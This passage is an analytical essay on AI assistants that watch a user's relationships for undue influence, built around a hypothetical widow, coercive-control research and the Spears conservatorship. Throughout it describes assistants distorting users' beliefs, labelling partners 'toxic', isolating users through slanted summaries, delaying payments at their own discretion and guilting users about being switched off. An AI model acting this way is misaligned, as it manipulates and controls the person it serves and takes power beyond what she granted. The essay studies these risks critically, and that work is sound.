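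### Who would stop confiding first

Surveillance can have a small effect on average but a large one on people with more to lose. The Brennan Center's *What Americans Actually Do When Government Watching* says that journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims substantially changed how they worked and lived because of surveillance. But Keller notes that most Muslim Americans in one survey knew no other Muslims who had changed how they used the internet. Both could be true if a minority made most of the changes.

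In private life, that minority would probably include people confiding about abuse, sexuality, faith or dissent. They could lose a home, a family or a job if they were exposed. Their conversations can also look like manipulation, as the 35-year-old woman's escape did. Her sister might have texted, "Don't tell him. Come tonight." If the sister had known that software was checking messages for haste and secrecy, she might not have sent that text.

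The man who comes out at 66 would have a similar problem. His new partner might encourage him to keep a secret from his wife, and a monitor that flagged this could scare him out of his first honest conversation in forty years. Fear of being flagged might also lead a priest to soften what he writes to the widow about sin, or a friend to soften their questions about the convert's community. Political dissenters may be affected too. Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* found that people in Kazakhstan who followed foreign media were normally more willing to answer political questions, but went quiet when reminded of surveillance. The effect should be weaker in the widow's case, because an assistant can't punish people the way the Kazakh state can punish its critics.

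People who need to communicate won't necessarily keep doing so freely when their data is collected. Daoust-Braun and colleagues surveyed 898 Swiss internet users and expected data collection to inhibit those with a strong need to communicate online less than others, but they did not find this. The survey was conducted at a single point in time and relied on self-reports, so it can't establish causation.

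A chilling effect could also make the detector less accurate. The adviser has a financial reason to keep seeing the widow, and he can persuade her in person. Her friends have no such incentive, and if being assessed makes them write less, she becomes more dependent on him. The assistant would then record a drop in contact with old friends, which is one of the warning signs, without being able to tell that its monitoring had helped cause the drop.

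### What technical protections leave

Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data on the user's own device or within one institution. Developers could also replace transcripts with scores, delete data quickly and prevent themselves from seeing any of it. Each protection deals with a different harm.

| Protection | Harm it removes or reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Leaks from the developer's servers, and court orders served on the developer | Access by anyone who has the widow's passcode |
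| Scores instead of transcripts | Exposure of what the friend wrote about her husband | A record that calls a named person manipulative |
| Short retention | Searches of old conversations years later | Everything that happens before deletion |
| No disclosure to the developer | Use of the friend's words for training or advertising | The assistant's own use of them against her |

Scores can be more damaging than the messages behind them. Someone who read the priest's letter could see that he was worried about a parishioner, while someone who found only a high score beside his name would assume he was exerting undue influence. He couldn't show that the assistant had misread a joke, because the message would no longer exist. Jenkins and colleagues describe the general problem that people need records to trace an AI agent's errors, but those records are themselves a form of surveillance. Keeping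 a short quotation with each high score would let the widow check the score, but it would also reduce the priest's privacy somewhat.

Deleting messages quickly conflicts with the purpose of the monitoring, because undue influence can take months. A developer might try to avoid this by deleting the messages but keeping a score based on them. But if the score worked like HRGuard's running total, which keeps 85% of its value at each turn, about a fifth of what a friend's message added would remain after ten more messages, so the message would still count against her after the assistant had deleted it.

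A developer that sees nothing can't train on the friend's messages, which may also help its case under a ruling like *Ambriz*. But it also can't find out how often its assistant is wrong. It could ask some principals to share their data for testing, but their contacts would have to agree too for the consent to mean much.

An assistant can also reveal its assessment through its actions. If it suggests a lawyer only when a score for undue influence is high, anyone who knows how the system works can infer that it suspects somebody. Asking everyone the same question before a large transfer avoids this, but the assistant then has little reason to read the messages beforehand.

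None of these protections changes what the friend knows when she writes to the widow. She can't see whether the software runs on the widow's phone or in a data centre, and it will assess her either way. She can avoid being assessed only if the assistant doesn't read her messages for this purpose at all. The widow could then tell her so, although both of them would have to trust the developer.

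## When the monitoring itself controls the principal

The widow has more to lose from relationship monitoring than her friends do. They can simply write to her less often. She relies on the assistant to pay her bills, keep her calendar and sort her messages, and if it also judges the people she trusts, it gains some influence over whom she goes on trusting. The worry fits into a short argument:

1. To detect undue influence in her relationships, the assistant has to know whom she depends on.
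2. It can discredit those people, or refuse to carry out choices they influenced.
3. She depends on the assistant.
4. It therefore holds the kind of power over her that it is looking for in other people.

### How well the premises hold up

Relationship monitoring makes the first premise true by design. The assistant's knowledge could do more harm than her doctor's or her bank's, because each of them knows only one part of her life and neither handles her messages to everyone else. Gaps in the assistant's knowledge don't make it safer. It can't hear what people tell her in person, so it may form a low opinion of a good friend from a few curt texts. Decision monitoring weakens the first premise a great deal, because an assistant that looks only at payments has little idea who she calls when she is low.

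Some evidence supports the second premise. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. In some, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave or block them. The users had usually asked for a verdict and seldom argued with it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Across all subjects, severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

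These figures measure potential because the conversations rarely showed what the user did next, and some of the partners may have deserved the label. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Still, Claude was judging people after hearing only the user's side, and the widow's assistant would often have to do the same. A monitor would also offer its opinion unprompted, whereas the users in the study had asked for Claude's.

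Criticism of the adviser is more like control when it comes from the assistant than when it comes from a human friend. The adviser probably knows what the principal's friends think of him and can answer them, but he can't answer an accusation he doesn't know the assistant has made. The assistant can also influence her less noticeably than a friend can, by mentioning his messages last or summarising them in a way that makes him sound pushy.

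On the third premise, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, expect people to depend on assistants more deeply than on earlier technology, because assistants take on more consequential tasks across more of a person's life. The widow could switch to another assistant, but she would lose years of records and have to set up her bills again, and she might not want to leave even if she should. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A widow who let the assistant choose her friends might therefore be more satisfied with it than most users are.

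Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that the assistant is in a position to exert undue influence. Undue influence itself requires excessive persuasion and an unfair result. The principal's lawyer and doctor are in much the same position, which the law allows, though it subjects their dealings with her to closer scrutiny.

Closer examination here might follow the rule in *Rice v. Clark*, which can require the recipient of a gift to disprove undue influence. Suppose the widow's bank supplies her assistant, and the assistant talks her out of moving her savings to the adviser. This roughly matches the rule's three conditions, because she trusts the assistant, it takes part in her decision, and the bank keeps her deposits. The rule concerns wills and gifts, so this is only an analogy, but it is a good reason to make the supplier justify such interventions rather than make the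 widow prove that one was wrong.

### The screening tool applied to the assistant

California's investigators use a checklist called the *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)*, and a caseworker could fill it in with the assistant as the suspected influencer. The table lists ten of the checklist's warning signs.

| Warning sign | Which assistants it fits | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
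| Position of trust | Any capable one | It acts on her behalf |
| Access to finances, documents or private information | Any capable one | It needs her bank details to pay her bills |
| Knowledge of her vulnerability | Any that monitors for undue influence | It looks for grief, illness and isolation |
| Control of access to information | Any capable one, to some degree | It summarises her messages |
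| Control of her finances | Any with permission to delay or refuse payments | Her money waits until it is satisfied |
| Change of usual lawyer, doctor or bank | A badly behaved one | It replaces her lawyer without a good reason |
| Isolation from visitors, telephone or mail | A badly behaved one | It hides messages or declines invitations unasked |
| Distrust and "poisoned" relationships | A badly behaved one | It calls people manipulative on thin evidence |
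| Use of affection or intimidation | A badly behaved one | It tries to make her feel guilty for turning it off |
| Repeated requests that benefit the influencer | A badly behaved one | It keeps recommending its supplier's products |

A caseworker can't tell a good assistant from a bad one by signs that fit any capable assistant, just as access to the house doesn't show whether someone is a good carer or a thief. The caseworker would have to look at behaviour and results.

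Protecting someone from undue influence can look a lot like exerting it. If the assistant warns the widow about the adviser's charges, it may make her distrust him. If it suggests a lawyer he didn't choose, she may change lawyers. If it delays the transfer, she loses control of her bank account for a week, which is one of the outcomes on the form. The adviser could truthfully tell her that a machine reads her messages, can hold up her money and has been casting doubt on her new friend.

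A caseworker who heard that a person had done this would ask who gained, whether anything happened in secret, and whether the widow could check what she had heard. An assistant that pointed to a clause in the adviser's contract would raise little concern on these points, but one that kept a private score for him and steered her away without telling her why would raise much more, even if the score was right.

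### Coercive control and watching a person's contacts

A jealous husband who reads his wife's messages learns whom she talks to, and once she knows he reads them, he also influences that choice. This is why domestic abuse researchers treat monitoring as part of the abuse, not just preparation for it.

In *Coercive Control* (2007), Evan Stark argued that the usual focus on assaults and injuries misses much of what abusers do, and called the abuse a crime against liberty. His examples include logs of what a woman eats and rules about how she dresses. Veteran Feminists of America's *Evan Stark Obit* (2024) says he thought the main means of control was "the micro-regulation of everyday behaviors". Abusers may also use violence, cut women off from their friends, and restrict their access to money, food and transport. BCSTH's *Coercive Control* (2022) quotes Stark's description of men who go through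 phone messages, computers, drawers and handbags, trying to reach "every place that you might breathe the air of a free person".

A submission to the NSW Parliament in Australia argues that stalking, threats and surveillance are more serious offences when they are part of coercive control than when they occur separately. If so, nobody can judge a monitor from its list of permissions alone. The same access to a calendar could help a forgetful woman get to the dentist or help her husband find out that she had seen a divorce lawyer.

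Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, describe how partners, parents, adult children, carers and friends invade each other's privacy. They expect such people to want location, lists of friends, calendars and communications most. Relationship monitoring needs nearly the same data. In a survey they cite, 85% of US domestic violence shelters had worked with survivors who had been stalked by GPS, and 75% with survivors who had been eavesdropped on remotely. Even a busy shelter counts after one such case, so these percentages don't show how many survivors had this experience.

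Many of these people mean well. Levy and Schneier write that "the line between watching and watching over is a blurry one", and one person can do both. Their example is a husband who wants to know when his wife is on her way home so that he can start dinner, but also to make sure she isn't near a certain house. Similarly, Chayn warns that abusers may present financial control as help or protection, then respond with guilt, anger or threats when the other person tries to be more independent.

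A monitoring assistant is only partly comparable to the men Stark wrote about, who could back up their rules with violence and benefited from women's unequal position in society. The assistant can't hit anyone, and it may have no interest in whether the widow obeys. But it can ask questions, delay payments and perhaps tell her lawyer, and even these mild sanctions could regulate her behaviour. Suppose it asked about the adviser after every lunch, and she began seeing him less, or leaving her phone at home, to avoid the questions. She would be organising her friendships around the monitor, whether or not the adviser was honest.

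### When an abuser runs the monitor

The danger is much greater if the assistant reports to someone who does want to control her. He may not need technical skill. Levy and Schneier point out that people who live together can often see each other's screens and passcodes, and know the answers to each other's security questions. In one case they cite, a woman unlocked her husband's phone with his finger while he slept. Abusers also repurpose apps made for tracking children.

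Suppose the adviser sets up the widow's assistant. He could tell it that her two old friends have been asking for money, and ask it to let him know if they get in touch. It would then treat the friends as suspects and him as the person protecting her. If she rang a lawyer, he might find out before the lawyer rang back. Taking over an existing assistant would help him even more, because he would also get its records of whom she confides in and what worries her.

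In the earlier example of 10,000 principals, the detector correctly flagged 160 of the 200 people under undue influence. If a quarter of the 200 influencers got into their victims' accounts and silenced the alarms, it would flag only 120, and those 50 influencers could use it to monitor their victims. The detector would still flag more victims than it exposed, but many correct alarms achieve nothing, while an influencer could use what he learned every day. The calculation also leaves out controlling partners who want to know where the principal goes but aren't after money.

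Developers may fail to consider this threat at all. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. Together, the analyses covered 29 types of attacker but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers.

Consent gives limited protection, because the person who wants the monitoring may be able to consent for the person being watched. Levy and Schneier describe this problem with cameras in nursing homes. If a resident can't consent, the decision usually passes to a representative, who is most often the relative who wants the camera. Most of the US states that had regulated these cameras by 2020 didn't account for disagreements between residents and relatives. Similarly, a son with power of attorney could enrol his mother in relationship monitoring, and he might be the person whose influence it should detect.

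Turning the monitor off can alert an abuser, just as a new password can. Levy and Schneier report that advocates sometimes advise victims to leave the abuser's access in place because removing it could provoke worse abuse. They criticise Apple for telling the other person in the chat when someone stops sharing their location. An assistant that announced "monitoring has ended" on a shared tablet would make the same mistake.

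### Power that nobody uses

Even if no abuser gets in, the developer is honest, and the assistant never interferes, the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still object to the monitoring. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even without using it. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may leave the slave alone for years, but the slave still has to keep him happy because he could change his mind at any time.

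Pettit accepts some interference. In 1997 he held that interference is not arbitrary if something forces it to follow the interests and ideas of the person it affects. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he put more emphasis on whether that person controls the interference. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and make him promise to return it only at a day's notice, he interferes with you when he refuses to hand it over tonight. But he doesn't dominate you, because he is acting on your terms and you can get the key back tomorrow.

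By this standard, an assistant that could decide for itself when to question, delay or report the widow would dominate her, however rarely it did so. If it seems odd to say that an assistant has a will, the developer can be treated as the master instead, because it could change the assistant's behaviour overnight with an update. The widow would have little hold over either. A meddling friend might stop if she made them feel ashamed, but Manzini and colleagues note that an assistant is invulnerable to ordinary sanctions such as a user's anger, disappointment or loss of trust.

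Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that unused power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. A master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little. If they are right, a good record could make the assistant acceptable, whereas Pettit would want the widow to have control over it whatever its record. The dispute matters less for software than for people, because the record of last year's version is weak evidence about the next one. Even someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer therefore has a reason to want limits that an update can't remove.

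### The case for protecting her anyway

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives little support to anyone who wants to stop the transfer. Mill held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him, but he allowed an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, others may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man understands this, Mill thought others should warn him and let him cross. An adviser with high charges is much more like a risky bridge than a broken one.

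Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986), under the name of soft paternalism. He argued that the state may stop people from harming themselves if their choice is substantially involuntary, or intervene temporarily if that is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. Force, deception and clouded judgement can all make a choice less voluntary, and Feinberg wanted a higher standard of voluntariness for grave or irreversible risks. He was writing about criminal law, but the principle is easy to apply to a private assistant. It supports holding up the widow's life savings for a few days while someone makes sure she understands the terms, but not refusing her once the choice is clearly hers, even if the investment is foolish.

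Soft paternalism limits interference with the widow's choices, but its weak point is that it gives much less guidance on how closely someone may watch her to decide whether to interfere. Anyone who wants to know whether she chose freely has a reason to look into the adviser, then her friends, then what she was like before. If her choices count as voluntary only after someone has inspected her relationships, she will have to submit to inspection whenever she does something surprising.

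A defender of monitoring can also use Pettit's argument to support it. If the adviser has gained power over the principal, she is already dominated, and leaving her alone leaves her under his control. Pettit would accept part of this reply. He thinks the state should protect people from private power, such as a husband's or an employer's. But he also insists that the state must answer to the people it protects, or they will just have exchanged one master for another. So the reply justifies some protection, but the protector must still answer to the principal. The reply also applies only to people who really have an influencer. At a base rate of 2%, constant monitoring might free two people in every 100 from an influencer's power, but it would subject the other 98 to a new one.

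### Conservatorship and the Britney Spears case

California courts already protect people from undue influence by giving someone else power over them. Under section 1801 of the state's Probate Code, a judge may appoint a conservator for the estate of someone who is substantially unable to manage their own finances or to resist fraud or undue influence. The proof must be clear and convincing, and isolated incidents of carelessness with money aren't enough. The CUIST also lists a referral for conservatorship first among its possible next steps. Conservatorship gives the conservator a great deal of power over someone who is already vulnerable to other people's power, and the law relies on courts, investigators and lawyers to stop the conservator from abusing it.

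In 2008 a Los Angeles court made James Spears conservator for his daughter, the singer Britney Spears, after ambulances had twice taken her to hospital for involuntary psychiatric evaluations. Her mental health was the main concern, so the case was only partly about undue influence. But protecting her from other people became one of the reasons for watching her, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald carried in September 2021.

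The main source was Alex Vlasov, who had worked for nine years at Black Box, the security firm her father hired. He said the firm had copied her iCloud account onto another device, which let her father and an employee of her business managers, Tri Star, follow her texts, video calls, notes, photographs and browsing. The firm's head had told him this was to protect her from harm and bad influences. Screenshots indicated that her father had monitored her conversations with her mother, her boyfriend, close friends and her court-appointed lawyer. Vlasov also had more than 180 hours of audio that he said came from a device hidden in her bedroom. The Times reviewed the recordings to confirm their authenticity, and people with first-hand knowledge of the conservatorship supported his account of how the security team controlled her life.

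The people he accused denied wrongdoing. James Spears's lawyer said that everything he did was within the authority the court had given him, and was done with the knowledge and consent of "Britney, her court-appointed attorney, and/or the ...". The "and/or" leaves open whether Britney had agreed. In August 2020, when her own lawyer asked whether anyone was monitoring her new phone, another of James Spears's lawyers replied that he had no access to her calls, voicemail or texts. Black Box's lawyer said the firm had always acted within professional, ethical and legal bounds. Tri Star's lawyer called the allegations about its employee untrue, and Oxygen's *Britney Spears' Former Managers Deny Knowing About Listening Device In Her Bedroom* reports that the company also denied knowing of any device in Britney's bedroom. It was unclear whether the court knew about or had approved the surveillance.

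A judge suspended James Spears as conservator of the estate later that September, and the conservatorship ended in November. In documents her lawyers filed the following year, an investigator said James Spears had received more than $6 million from her estate and Tri Star more than $18 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britney Spears’ lawyer* (2022). Conservators and managers are entitled to payment, so the totals don't prove misconduct, but people living off an arrangement are badly placed to judge whether it should continue.

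The Spears case is useful for its detail about how a protective arrangement could defeat its own safeguards, though much of it remains disputed and one case can't establish how often conservators abuse their power. The court appointed a lawyer for Spears and sent an investigator to see her from time to time. If Vlasov is right, the monitoring included her messages to the lawyer, and some of the bedroom recordings date from around the time of the investigator's visit in 2016. He also said that her father and others followed her attempt to hire a different lawyer in 2019, while she was in a mental health facility.

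By Vlasov's account, the firm billed more than $100,000 in 2014 for investigating and following Spears's boyfriend, David Lucado. Lucado thought he may have been a target because he was encouraging her to understand her legal rights. The firm later prepared a report on fans campaigning against the conservatorship, and rated one a high risk because of the information she created and shared. Anyone who believed the conservatorship was protecting Spears would naturally see the people urging her to leave it as bad influences.

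An assistant could make this mistake without greed or malice. Suppose one of the widow's old friends tells her to get rid of the assistant because it is spying on her. A detector trained to flag people who separate a principal from her sources of help might well raise the friend's score. The developer would have to ensure that criticism of the assistant never counts as a sign of undue influence.

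### Conditions that would keep monitoring from becoming control

The most commonly suggested condition is transparency, meaning the widow should be able to see everything the assistant has concluded about the people around her. A page of scores alone wouldn't achieve much. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes a better test, which is whether users can accurately describe why the agent made a recommendation, what the alternatives are and what it is unsure about. Levy and Schneier would add a record of who has looked at the data. Norway, for example, makes everyone's salary public but lets people see who has searched for theirs. Such a record wouldn't keep the adviser out, but the widow might notice that somebody had opened her file at two in the morning. The drawback of showing her the conclusions is that anyone with her passcode can read them too, so the assistant should draw as few as it can.

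The principal should also be able to contest the assistant's conclusions about her adviser. If the assistant decides whether her correction is right, it is reviewing its own judgment, but if her word is final, the adviser can tell her what to say. It is better to give her the final word and accept that risk, provided that her main protection doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion of the adviser.

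The principal has to be able to end the monitoring without anyone's permission, and preferably without anyone noticing. As with other advance arrangements, an influencer can use the same exit to remove her from the monitoring. On Pettit's view, a waiting period is acceptable if she chose it herself, because it works like the promise about the key, but not if the developer imposed it or could extend it whenever it was worried about her. Levy and Schneier also recommend asking people from time to time whether their sharing preferences have changed, which would help a principal who had forgotten what she agreed to.

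The assistant should have no power to block, hide, delay or answer messages from people the principal knows, unless she names the person and asks for it. It could still filter scam calls from strangers, with a list of blocked numbers that she can check. It should have no access to her conversations with lawyers, doctors, domestic-abuse services or anyone who handles complaints about the assistant. The Spears allegations are the best argument for that rule, although it means the assistant would miss a crooked lawyer.

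Rules about blocking won't stop an assistant from isolating her by gentler means. If a friend writes, "I miss you, and I don't like that man," the assistant could truthfully report either that the friend misses her or that the friend is complaining about the adviser again. A developer would have to follow real users for months to catch a habit of choosing summaries like the second. *ComBodied Agents* suggests measuring whether an agent encourages human contact, avoids isolating the user, and refrains from presenting itself as their only or best source of support.

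Existing tests are much shorter, and their results are not reassuring. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found low to moderate support for users' agency among the assistants it tested. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a good average could hide the failing that matters most in a monitor. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations that tested for one, but avoided the harm in only 53.1% of those that tested for a harm. These aren't rates for everyday use, because the benchmark covers subjects as different as learning and physical health, and its simulated users put pressure on the models. Each conversation lasted only six turns, far too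 few to test whether a user gradually loses touch with friends.

The assistant's discretion is probably the most important thing to limit. If the assistant delays a payment whenever it suspects the adviser, it has power over the widow, because it decides when to become suspicious. It has far less power if it follows a rule she accepted in January and delays for a week every payment of more than a quarter of her savings to a new recipient. It doesn't need to judge the adviser, and she doesn't need to please it. Like any fixed limit, the rule has gaps, but she would know in advance exactly what the assistant could do to her, and nothing the adviser or her friends wrote could change that.
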